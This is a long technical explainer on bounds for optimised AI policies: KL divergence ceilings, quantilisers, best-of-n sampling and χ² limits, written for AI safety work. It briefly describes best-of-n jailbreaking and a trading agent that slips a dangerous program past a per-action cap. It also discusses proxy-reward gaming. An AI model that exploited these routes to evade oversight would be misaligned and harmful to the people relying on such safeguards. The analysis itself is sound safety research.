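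One commenter noted that the result is an old one from information theory textbooks, where it serves as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. The same commenter questioned the assumption that all influence on later events passes through each link in the chain. This assumption fails for an agent that keeps acting while the effects of its first action spread. We can fix this by treating the entire episode, with all its actions and observations, as the first link. The chain rule gives the episode's divergence, and Wentworth's argument covers everything afterwards.

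A limit on divergence does not limit the size of an effect. Another commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then remakes the world. The code is so short that the probability of producing it by random typing isn't astronomically small, so by this measure the sender has done little optimising. The reply was that the sender has not chosen the superintelligence's aims, and that steering it would take more bits. This is correct, but it won't reassure anyone who fears most of the possible aims. For a safety bound, q must therefore include every route to the outcome, including those where another system causes nearly all of the effect. A catastrophe that a short message can trigger may have a larger q than its scale suggests.

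### Compared with what?

The most persistent objection to Wentworth's theorem concerns the reference distribution, which corresponds to the base policy. It began with a reader who wanted to check the idea on an online video game. The game takes 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, so a player makes 36 million inputs in an hour. The reader concluded that even perfect play could not make an outcome likely unless it already had a probability of at least one in 2 to the power of 36 million.

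That figure assumes that the game would receive random inputs without the player. Other commenters objected that a game with nobody at the keyboard receives no inputs. If the reference is "no inputs", pressing a single key has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. If the reference is random typing, they argued, the result is trivial, because any particular sequence of key presses had that tiny probability by definition. One commenter suggested a statistical model of how an unthinking player would press the keys as a compromise.

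The theorem holds for every reference distribution, so this objection does not refute it, but the choice of reference determines whether the resulting number is informative. In AI training, the base policy provides this compromise, because a language model puts most of its probability on sensible text and still gives at least a little to almost every token. The divergence from the base policy is therefore usually finite, and the outcomes it rarely produces are not rare merely because there are so many possible texts.

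The KL bound compares the trained system with a deployed base model. Without the trained system, though, a company might deploy no system, and a customer would get no reply. If the base model would do harm in one conversation out of a hundred, a divergence of zero guarantees only that the trained system would do harm at the same rate.

### When the world responds differently

The w terms cancelled from the chain rule because they were the same under both policies, and Wentworth's proof needs the same condition at every link. We have to assume this condition when comparing the policies, because we can't derive it mathematically. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the assumption explicit by running both policies in the true dynamics of the system.

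The assumption allows people to react to a policy's outputs in any way, but it fails if they react to something else that differs between the two cases, as the shop's customers would if news of its generous program led them to invent complaints. Suppose a hospital tests an advice program whose replies contain a dangerous dose one time in 10,000. The trial makes the doctors wary, and they leave only 1% of the replies unchecked, so the chance that a dangerous dose gets through is one in a million. The hospital then announces a new version, which the doctors trust enough to leave half the replies unchecked. Even if the new version's policy is identical to the old one, the chance is now 50 in a million. The measured divergence is zero, so the ceiling should be one in a million, but the true chance is fifty times higher.

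The missing divergence is in the doctors' behaviour. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) derives the divergence between two decision processes that differ in both their dynamics and their policies. The environment's probabilities then stay inside the logarithm, and each step contributes one term for the action and another for the environment's response. In the hospital, the response term is about 1.6 nats per reply, which a comparison of the two versions' texts leaves out entirely.

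In principle the developers could add this term to D, but they would have to measure how people's habits had changed. It is more practical to redefine q as the probability of the outcome if the base policy were deployed in the same conditions as the new one, with the same announcement and the same trusting doctors. In the example, q is then 50 in a million, and the ceiling holds again. However, the developers have to estimate q for conditions that may never have existed. They also need to redefine q in this way if they tested the base policy without internet access but give the optimised policy a connection, or if attackers target only the newer system.

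### Limits that come from information

Control theory has a related family of theorems, in which the scarce resource is what the policy knows about the world. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved the best known. They compare a blind policy, whose actions do not depend on the state of the world, with a sighted one, whose actions do. Both try to reduce the entropy of the world, which is the average uncertainty about its state in bits. For an initial state X, an action A and a final state Y, the theorem is

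H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

Here ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any distribution of initial states. I(X;A) is the mutual information between state and action, meaning the number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

In their simplest example, the world is a single bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. If the controller doesn't look at the bit first, neither choice reduces the uncertainty. A controller that looks can flip the bit only when it is 1, so the bit always ends up as 0. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, one bit of information reduces the entropy by exactly one bit.

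The proof uses an idea from *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, in which Touchette and Lloyd analyse controllers that observe the state before acting. On the occasions when a sighted policy takes a particular action, it behaves just like a blind policy that always takes that action, except that the initial states come from a narrower distribution. The entropy reduction on those occasions therefore cannot exceed ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind. Since H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A) and H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), the theorem follows.

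*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, uses a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The best blind guess lowers the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first digit can lower it to 4.85, and one who sees all five can lower it to zero.

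The bound can be loose. A player who sees four digits can lower the entropy by 2.17 bits, to 2.83. *Proof Explained* shows that ΔH_blind in this game is 1 bit, which a blind player achieves when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. An observer can conclude only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, when the player had four. Running the game only with strings that end in 1 raises this lower bound to 3 bits. *Proof Explained* also describes a game in which a wrong guess scrambles the string, so blind players facing an uncertain start increase the entropy. If ΔH_blind referred only to that start, the inequality would be false, because a fully informed player's advantage over blind players would exceed the information used.

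Unlike the chain rule for KL divergence, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not extend neatly to many steps. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the inequality. The inequality leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, and other strategies may violate it.

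Low entropy is also an odd goal, because a perfectly predictable world can still be bad. In 2026 a fellow of Dovetail Research generalised the theorem to policies that aim at a chosen distribution of outcomes. The loss is now the average KL divergence, with the goal distribution as the first argument and the policy's actual outcome distribution as the second. The theorem compares a policy with a version of it that chooses actions with the same overall frequencies but without the extra information. The policy must have at least as much of that information as the reduction in loss minus a correction term. The correction is zero when the policy matches the goal distribution exactly.

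The fellow's first example is a person who needs to go out suitably equipped on a day with a 50% chance of rain. The person can take an umbrella, leave it behind, or stay at home. Someone who cannot see the weather does best by choosing between the first two with equal probability, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who chooses correctly 99% of the time has a loss of 0.010 nats, an improvement of 0.683 nats. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem can't show that this person looked outside, because someone who never looks can reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero by staying at home every day and always failing.

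This example shows that the proof needs the correction term. If the 1% of errors are all cases of choosing the wrong one of the two ways to go out, the mutual information between the weather and the person's choice is 0.637 nats. The improvement is 0.683 nats, so an improvement does not always require at least as much mutual information. The correction term must be at least the difference, 0.046 nats.

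### Knowing more and departing further

These theorems limit how much better a policy can do than one that cannot see its input, whereas the KL ceiling limits how much more often a policy can reach an outcome than the base policy does. Either mutual information or KL divergence can be positive while the other is zero. If the shop's program gave everyone a full refund without reading the complaints, its mutual information with them would be zero, but its divergence from the base policy would be four bits. A base policy that reads every complaint closely may have high mutual information with them, and if training leaves it unchanged, its divergence is zero.

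*Do-Divergence* considers Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. It compares this demon with a blind one that makes each door movement as often as the real one but chooses when without looking at the molecules. The KL divergence of the real demon's outcomes from the blind demon's is at most the mutual information between the real demon's actions and its observations. If the gas has n molecules, the blind demon gets them all onto the right-hand side with a probability of about one in 2ⁿ. Making that outcome certain takes n bits of divergence, so the real demon needs at least n bits of information from its observations. This argument applies the KL ceiling with a blinded copy of the policy as the base policy.

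If a base policy ignores its observations, the KL divergence of any other policy from it equals the mutual information between that other policy's actions and observations, plus the divergence between the two policies' overall action frequencies. A KL budget therefore also limits how much the optimised policy's actions can depend on its observations. This limit does not follow if the base policy uses its observations, as every language model does.

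The second part is more worrying for safety. An agent can delete every file it can reach without knowing what the files contain, so restricting its information would not prevent the deletion. A KL budget can make the deletion less likely if the base policy almost never deletes all those files and the budget covers the whole episode.

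## Quantilisers and best-of-n sampling: limiting the likelihood ratio

A KL budget limits the average log likelihood ratio, so an optimised policy can stay within it and still make one rare action billions of times as likely. Capping the likelihood ratio itself prevents this. If no action can be more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, then no outcome can be either, so the probability of a one-in-a-million accident can rise to at most one in a hundred thousand.

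Caps of this kind grew out of soft optimisation, the idea that an AI system should pursue its objective only to a limited degree. The simplest version is satisficing, which means accepting any action that scores above some threshold. A satisficing system could take even the strangest of the acceptable actions, and one effective way to pass a threshold is to build a second AI that maximises the score.

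Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser as a more precise kind of satisficer. It chooses at random among high-scoring actions, in the same proportions as the base policy would. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, explains that if the base policy would hardly ever hand its decisions to a second, maximising AI, the quantiliser will rarely do so either, however well that would score.

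### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser ranks the available actions by estimated utility and works down the list until it has covered a fraction f of the base policy's probability. It then samples from the covered actions, making each 1/f times as likely as under the base policy, and never takes the others. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets whatever probability remains, so its likelihood ratio is below 1/f. With f = 1, the quantiliser copies the base policy. As f shrinks towards zero, it comes to choose the highest-ranked action that the base policy ever takes.

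Suppose the shop's customers rate full refunds highest, then partial refunds, then requests for details, then apologies. Under the base policy, each kind of refund has a probability of 1/16. A quantiliser with f = 1/4 samples from the top-rated quarter of the base policy's probability. Refunds make up half of that quarter and requests for details make up the rest, so the quantiliser offers each kind of refund with probability 1/4, asks for details with probability 1/2, and never apologises. The total probability of a refund rises from 1/8 to 1/2, a fourfold increase, which is the most that f = 1/4 permits.

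The general proof is short. Every action satisfies π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/f, and adding this up over the actions in the target gives

p ≤ q/f.

The same limit holds when the target is a later event, because we can weight each action in the sum by its chance of leading to that event. The weights can also be non-negative costs, so the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/f times the base policy's. In MIRI's examples, f = 0.1 allows at most a tenfold increase and f = 0.01 at most a hundredfold increase.

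MIRI's motivating example is an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose human traders do £1,000 of unintended damage a day on average. A quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of their actions does at most £10,000 of damage a day on average, even if its designers never thought about crashes. This bound requires costs to be non-negative, because negative costs are benefits that lower the human average, and a quantiliser may discard the actions that produce them.

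### Why no other policy does better under the same guarantee

Suppose designers cannot list every possible harm, so they cannot write them all into the objective. They know only that the base policy does a tolerable amount of harm on average. They want a guarantee that, whatever the harm turns out to be, the optimised policy's expected harm will be at most ten times the base policy's.

Only a cap on every action's likelihood ratio can provide this. If a policy takes some action more than ten times as often as the base policy does, all the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then grow more than tenfold. To get the highest expected score within the cap, a policy gives the best action ten times its base probability, does the same for the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. This is a quantiliser with f = 0.1. Compared with it, any other policy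 within the cap shifts some probability to actions that score lower or the same.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's theorem and uses it to warn about other ways to combine imitation with optimisation. One common approach picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human demonstrations. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the potential loss from always taking it has no limit.

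The theorem's conclusion depends on the designers not knowing which actions are dangerous. If they know that the danger lies in a few recognisable actions, they can do better by banning those actions and optimising freely over the rest.

### When imitating or maximising is better

Carey asks when a quantiliser offers a better guarantee than either extreme. He splits an action's true performance into a proxy reward (the measured objective that the system optimises) and a hidden reward (everything the designers left out). The base policy comes from human demonstrations, which lose at most k points of hidden reward on average.

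If the hidden reward is never positive, the quantiliser's expected performance is at least

(average proxy reward in the top fraction f) − k/f.

Suppose the demonstrations average 10 points of proxy reward, the top tenth average 33, the top hundredth 56, and k is 1. Imitation guarantees 9 points and a quantiliser with f = 0.1 guarantees 23. With f = 0.01 the guarantee falls to −44, because the possible hidden loss has grown to 100 points. If the demonstrations were worse, with k equal to 10, even a quantiliser that kept the top half would have a lower guarantee than imitation. The formula helps in choosing f because the gain in proxy reward usually slows as f shrinks, while the possible loss keeps growing in proportion to 1/f.

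The guarantee weakens quickly if actions can also have hidden benefits. If an action can be worth up to c points more than its proxy reward, Carey's bound falls by a further c(1 − f)/f. With f = 0.1 and c = 5, this is 45 points, which lowers the guarantee from 23 to −22. In the worst case, every action in the nine tenths that the quantiliser discards has a hidden benefit of 5 points, and every action in the tenth that it keeps has a hidden loss of 55. These benefits and losses nearly cancel across the demonstrations, which lose only 1 point on average.

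If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI mentions the same weakness, noting that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. For example, an emergency dispatcher's routine decisions save many lives and lead to a few deaths. A quantiliser that ranks those decisions by how quickly each call ends might keep the ones that lead to deaths and discard the ones that save lives.

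In the remaining case, where hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, Carey proves that the best guarantee comes from one of the extremes, either copying the demonstrations or fully maximising the proxy. Quantilising therefore makes sense when the demonstrations are decent and the proxy tends to overstate how good an action is and seldom understates it by much. Many feared AI failures fit this description because they involve a high score for something nobody wanted.

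### One quantiliser, three ceilings

A quantiliser that keeps the top 1/e of the base policy's probability, or about 37%, has a likelihood ratio of e, about 2.72, for everything it does. Its KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is exactly 1 nat, so we can compare this cap on the likelihood ratio with a KL budget of 1 nat.

The χ² divergence, a third measure that lies between the two, is the variance of the likelihood ratio under the base policy. For a quantiliser, the ratio is 1/f with probability f and zero otherwise, so the variance is 1/f − 1. With f = 1/e, this is e − 1, or about 1.72.

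The χ² divergence has its own ceiling, which follows from a basic fact about covariance. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which averages 1 under the base policy, and let T be 1 when the target occurs and 0 when it does not. The average of L·T under the base policy is p, and the average of T is q, so p − q is the covariance of L and T. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. These are √χ² for L and √(q(1 − q)) for T, which gives

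p ≤ q + √( q(1 − q)χ² ).

If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is no larger than this quantiliser's can reach it with a probability of at most about 9.5%. The limit is about 0.13% if we cap the χ² divergence at the quantiliser's value instead, and about 0.00027% if we cap the largest likelihood ratio. The table repeats the calculation for other quantilisers.

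| Fraction kept (f) | KL (nats) | Ceiling under KL | χ² | Ceiling under χ² | Largest ratio | Ceiling under ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 6.8% | 1 | 0.10% | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 1/e | 1 | 9.5% | 1.72 | 0.13% | 2.72 | 0.00027% |
| 1/10 | 2.30 | 20% | 9 | 0.30% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1/100 | 4.61 | 38% | 99 | 1.0% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1/1,000 | 6.91 | 55% | 999 | 3.2% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

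Every budget in the table lets a policy reach an outcome with certainty if the base policy already reaches it half the time. The stricter measures therefore don't prevent a policy from reliably reaching good outcomes that are already common. With a ratio cap of 2, a policy can turn an even chance into a certainty, while the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome rises to at most two in a million.

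The differences grow as the outcome becomes rarer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves this for a single rare action with base probability δ. The highest probability that a policy can give the action shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL budget, √δ under a fixed χ² budget, and δ under a ratio cap. If the action's base probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the ceiling under a 1-nat KL budget roughly halves, while the ceiling under a fixed χ² budget falls a thousandfold and the ceiling under a ratio cap falls a millionfold.

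The paper uses three actions, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, to illustrate how χ² treats common and rare actions differently. Always taking one of the common actions gives a χ² divergence of 1.04, while always taking the rare one gives 49, which is 47 times as much. The corresponding values of KL(optimised‖base) are 0.71 and 3.91 nats, less than a sixfold difference. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, instead limits KL(base‖optimised), which is infinite in both cases because the optimised policy never takes two of the three actions.

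### Imitating one's own successes

Some common training methods keep the χ² divergence small without being designed to. In success conditioning, a developer runs the base policy many times and trains it to imitate only the successful runs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that this exactly solves an optimisation problem with a limit on the χ² divergence.

For a single decision, the proof uses the covariance argument again. Let Q(a) be the probability of success after action a, and V the base policy's overall probability of success. By Bayes' rule, the share of successes that began with action a is π₀(a)·Q(a)/V. The new policy chooses a with this probability, so its likelihood ratio is Q(a)/V. Any policy's gain in success probability over the base policy is the covariance of its likelihood ratio with Q. For a given variance of the ratio, which is the χ² divergence, this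 covariance is largest when the ratio increases linearly with Q, as Q(a)/V does.

Suppose an apology satisfies a quarter of the shop's customers, a request for details satisfies half, and either refund satisfies everyone. The base policy succeeds 43.75% of the time. After training on its successes, it offers each refund one time in seven and succeeds 57.1% of the time. The relative gain is 0.306, which equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old.

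The paper shows that both numbers always equal the variance of Q(a) across the base policy's actions divided by V², which it calls the action-influence. In longer tasks, the two numbers are equal in every situation if we measure the gain from changing only the choice made there. The limit on the whole policy weights each situation by how often successful runs pass through it. How much the base policy's choices matter determines the size of the limit, so the developer doesn't set it.

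Success conditioning therefore fails by changing the policy too little. The gambler with two nearly equal levers goes from pulling the better one 50% of the time to 50.5%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best possible success rate. Developers can detect this failure before deployment by computing the χ² divergence from the two policies' probabilities along the successful runs, which requires no new trials.

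For a language model, where success depends only on the finished text, the method amounts to sampling whole texts and discarding those that fail. If success means scoring in the top tenth, the result is a quantiliser with f = 0.1.

The equivalence holds only if luck doesn't affect the score. A quantiliser ranks actions by their expected utility, whereas success conditioning selects runs that happened to go well. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* illustrates the difference with a hundred levers. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but vary widely. Training favours the reliable lever if success means a moderately high payment. If success means an extremely high one, training favours the most erratic levers, and average performance falls below the base policy's.

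### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest way to cap the likelihood ratio in practice. The system draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It can select a target output only if one appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability q of getting one in a single draw. So p ≤ nq, and the likelihood ratio never exceeds n. This holds for any selection rule, even one designed to cause harm.

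In Bostock's example of the doctor choosing between two drugs, a KL budget of one bit would let the probability of a stabbing rise from one in a trillion to 3%. If instead the trusted model writes two draft answers and the powerful model only picks one of them, the choice still conveys one bit, but the probability of a stabbing is at most two in a trillion.

If the trusted model names each of the two drugs half the time, both drafts name the wrong one in a quarter of cases, so the doctor gets the right drug only 75% of the time. Ten drafts raise this to 99.9%, and the probability of the stabbing is still at most ten in a trillion. A quantiliser with f = 1/2 would always name the right drug and keep the limit at two in a trillion, but using it would require knowing how often the trusted model names each drug.

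Under the same cap, best-of-n does slightly worse than a quantiliser because it spreads its probability less efficiently. A quantiliser with f = 1/10 multiplies the probability of every output in the top tenth by ten. Best-of-10 raises probability by close to ten times only for the very best outputs, and it leaves some probability on mediocre outputs, which are selected when the other draws are worse. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base policy with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 91% for n = 10, compared with 95% for the quantiliser.

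Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-n from its base policy is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Each output can be ranked by u, the share of the base policy's outputs that it scores above. The best of n draws has likelihood ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the selected outputs. The average of ln u over those outputs is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 this is 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for a quantiliser with the same cap on the likelihood ratio.

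Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. The derivation treats u as continuous, which is reasonable only if the n draws almost always differ, and with the two drugs they often don't. Even with unlimited drafts, selection can at most make the right drug certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

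They also show that if no single output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For long texts δ is usually tiny, and with δ = one in a million and n = 100 the error is below 0.02 nats. For yes-or-no questions and other short answers, the formula can be far too high. Developers can safely use it to stay within a KL budget, because it never understates the divergence. But using it to compare best-of-n with other methods at equal divergence may make best-of-n look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimate based on the base probability of the chosen output. In their numerical tests its average never fell below the true divergence, though they have not proved that it cannot.

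For rare outcomes, the KL divergence is the wrong number to use here because it gives a much looser limit than necessary. If we know only that a policy has a divergence of 1.40 nats, an outcome with a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy could have a probability of up to 13%. Knowing that the policy is best-of-10 lowers that limit to ten in a million.

Whoever controls n sets the cap. Beirami and colleagues note that people also use best-of-n for jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who draws 10,000 answers and keeps the most harmful has a 63% chance of getting a forbidden answer.

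### What happens over many steps

The caps on successive choices multiply. An agent that quantilises with f = 0.1 at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10⁶ times as likely, enough to make a one-in-a-million plan certain. KL budgets add up across steps, so six steps at 2.3 nats each allow a total of 13.8 nats. The caps for best-of-n also multiply when a system applies it to one block of text after another. Beirami and colleagues report that this blockwise version generally needs about a tenth as many draws for similar results, but best-of-4 on ten successive blocks has a cap of about a million.

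One remedy is to quantilise whole plans. Suppose an agent plays two rounds, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and scoring that many points, and the base policy picks uniformly at random. If the agent quantilises each round with f = 1/8, it always names numbers above 0.875 and averages a total of 1.875 points, with the likelihood ratio capped at 64. If it quantilises the pair of numbers with f = 1/8, it averages 1.67 points, with the ratio capped at 8. Planning the whole game in advance is harder in the real world, where the agent must respond to events. It then has to rank complete policies, including what each would do in situations that may never arise.

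Capping the likelihood ratio at each token is no substitute for capping it over the whole answer, because the per-token ratios multiply. To keep the ratio for a 2,000-token answer below ten, a quantiliser that acts on one token at a time could discard only about 0.12% of the base policy's probability at each token.

How much the multiplication matters depends on the kind of harm. If the harm in each round is separate and the rounds do not affect each other, quantilising every round with f = 0.1 raises the total expected harm at most tenfold, however many rounds there are. The multiplication becomes dangerous when harm depends on a combination of actions. Taylor's example is a trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute, with even odds under its base policy. A computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. The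 agent could write a dangerous AI this way without ever more than doubling the probability of any single trade.

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control, published in 2018, covers cases between these two. Her agent moves among a finite number of states, and its actions affect which state comes next. Each state may carry an unknown penalty, and the designers know only a limit on the base policy's expected total penalty, in which later penalties count for less. Kosoy proves that the worst possible penalty for the optimised policy then depends on the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time that the optimised policy spends in a state to the share that the base policy spends there. Later times count for less in these shares too. The quantilal policy maximises the average reward minus a fixed multiple of this largest ratio.

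Suppose a robot's base policy spends 1% of its time on a staircase where it might fall on someone. If the ratio is at most 5, the optimised policy spends at most 5% of its time there, however many steps the job takes. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that finds the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the algorithm requires a complete model of how actions lead to states, and penalties must be assigned to individual states. To cover the trading agent, a state would have to include the entire history of trades, and the ratios would multiply as before.

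Carey mentions another analysis of tasks with many steps, in which Everitt and colleagues (2017) studied quantilisation in ergodic problems (roughly, those where the agent can always get back to any situation). They considered reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward channel, where the reward that the agent observes can differ from the true one. A full maximiser might go to states where the observed reward is falsely high and stay there. Capping how often a policy visits each state, relative to the base policy, limits this. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in such states, a policy that visits no state more than ten times as often spends at most 10% of its time there.

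### What the cap leaves to the designers

A quantiliser doesn't remove dangerous plans from the top of its ranking. Suppose one plan in 200 under the base policy is dangerous (q = 0.005), and all the dangerous plans are shortcuts that score in the top hundredth. A quantiliser with f = 0.01 will then choose a dangerous plan half the time, which is the most that the limit p ≤ q/f allows. To reduce that chance to 1%, the designers would have to set f to at least 1/2. They can calculate this only if they have a reasonable upper limit for q.

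LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a page that collects discussions of the idea, lists a 2023 question about whether quantilisers should also exclude the very top of the ranking, where the suspicious plans may be. For example, a system could skip the top 1% and sample from the next 9%. Compared with sampling from the whole top 10%, this would raise the largest likelihood ratio from 10 to about 11 and lower the average score. By Taylor's theorem on quantilisers, this is a worse choice for designers who know nothing about where the harm lies, but it is a better one if they have reason to think that the proxy reward goes wrong mainly at the extremes.

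Harm must be rare under the base policy, because a quantiliser can multiply the probability of harm by up to 1/f. With f = 0.1, if the base policy causes some harm in 5% of cases, the quantiliser could cause it in up to 50%. MIRI acknowledges that a quantiliser's behaviour depends strongly on how its designers specify the base policy. The usual suggestion is to use human behaviour, but people also commit fraud and start wars, and a quantiliser that imitates them may rank such actions highly.

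A cap also limits good outcomes, and this matters most when they are rare. The research assistant that finds a cure once in a million attempts would need a cap of at least 500,000 to find it half the time. A cap that loose would also allow an equally rare catastrophe half the time, so it offers almost no advantage over a KL budget. Best-of-n would need about 693,000 drafts per attempt and a scorer that can recognise a cure. Starting from a better base policy, such as the work of leading experts, would make the good outcome less rare and allow a tighter cap. Taylor suggests another approach, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilisation. The designers require low impact only within a chosen domain and leave the system freer elsewhere, but they must decide in advance where the danger lies.

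Finally, a quantiliser may be hard to build. LessWrong describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and according to a reply in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, training one is an open problem. Sampling many outputs and choosing at random from the best is a workable approximation, but it is slow, so developers prefer to train a new model on the selected outputs. Carey, who trained such models for small control tasks, warns that they only approximate the true quantiliser and may not meet its guarantee.

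Even a very good approximation of a quantiliser may exceed the cap for rare outcomes. Suppose a quantiliser takes some action once in a million times, and a model trained to imitate it takes the action once in a thousand times but otherwise copies it perfectly. The standard measure of imitation error averages over the quantiliser's outputs, where the action hardly ever appears, so it is only 0.001 nats above its best possible value. The developer would be unlikely to notice from the training results that the action had become a thousand times more likely. Selecting outputs afresh each time the system runs preserves the cap, but requires n draws for every answer.

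## Proofs about expected reward: light tails, heavy tails and the χ² divergence

The ceiling on p applies to the probability of an outcome and to the average of any score between 0 and 1. But training raises an average reward, and the reward models that developers train to predict human preferences usually have no maximum. When the reward is unbounded, the amount a KL budget can raise its average depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the base policy.

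### The square-root bound

Let r(a) be the reward for action a, and μ its average under the base policy. Take any function g of the actions, and define a policy that multiplies each base probability by exp(g(a)) and rescales:

π_g(a) = π₀(a) · exp(g(a)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(g) under the base policy. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any optimised policy π,

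KL(π‖π_g) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[g] + ln Z,

where E_π[g] is the average of g under π. The left side is never negative, so E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln Z. This is one half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The other half is that a suitable g brings the two sides as close together as we like.

We are free to choose g, so let g = λ(r − μ) for some positive number λ. Dividing by λ gives

gain in average reward ≤ D/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_π₀[ exp(λ(r − μ)) ].

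A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm in the last term is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A normal distribution meets this condition with equality when σ is its standard deviation, so the definition covers rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The gain is then at most D/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2D)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2D).

Suppose the marks for a base policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base policy can raise the average mark by at most 20 points, and one at 8 nats by at most 40, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. A policy can reach the bound by shifting the whole distribution of marks upwards without changing its shape. Best-of-10 sampling raises the average by 15.4 points at 1.40 nats, close to the bound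 of 16.7.

The parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. For example, a reward that is 1 for an outcome with a base probability of one in a million, and 0 otherwise, has a standard deviation of 0.001, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 0.19. With this σ, the bound on the outcome's probability at 1 nat is 27%, the same as the sharpened Pinsker inequality gives. Using the standard deviation instead would give 0.14%, which is below the true maximum of 9.5%. It is therefore unsafe to estimate σ from a sample of ordinary outputs if rare outputs can earn much higher rewards.

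### The best policy for a given budget

The identity above also shows which policy earns the most reward for its divergence. With g = r/β for some positive β, it becomes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_g).

The left side is the objective developers maximise when they train with a KL penalty, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. Only the last term on the right depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_g. The best policy is therefore π_g, which multiplies every base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the developers limit the divergence to D instead of penalising it, the best policy has the same form, with β chosen so that its divergence equals D.

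The shop's optimised policy has this form if customers give one star to an apology or a request for details, two to a partial refund and five to a full refund. If each star doubles an action's weight, β is 1.44 stars per nat. The base probabilities of 1/2, 3/8, 1/16 and 1/16 become weights of 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 2. Dividing these by their sum, 4, gives the optimised probabilities of 1/4, 3/16, 1/16 and 1/2. The average rating rises from 1.31 stars to 3.06, at a KL divergence of 0.74 nats from the base policy. No other policy with the same divergence has a higher average rating.

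Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this calculation as an application of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that an action is the right one, and the best policy is the posterior. Before training, the shop's program was eight times as likely to apologise as to offer a full refund. The four-star difference is sixteen-to-one evidence for the refund, so the trained program is twice as likely to offer the refund as to apologise. Training with a KL penalty moves the policy closer to this posterior, a procedure called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that covers whole sequences of states, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the policy approaches the posterior only as training converges.

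This reading explains why a penalised policy keeps some of the base policy's variety. Without the penalty, the best policy would offer every customer a full refund. One objection is that if the reward is right, the policy should give the best reply every time, and designers who want variety should reward it. But the reward is usually a proxy, and the base policy may contain information about good replies that the reward lacks, so the case for staying close to the base policy is strongest when the reward is least reliable.

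In the Bayesian reading, if the reward model overrates an action by 20β, the error has the same effect as evidence favouring that action by 485 million to one.

### Heavier tails and proxy rewards

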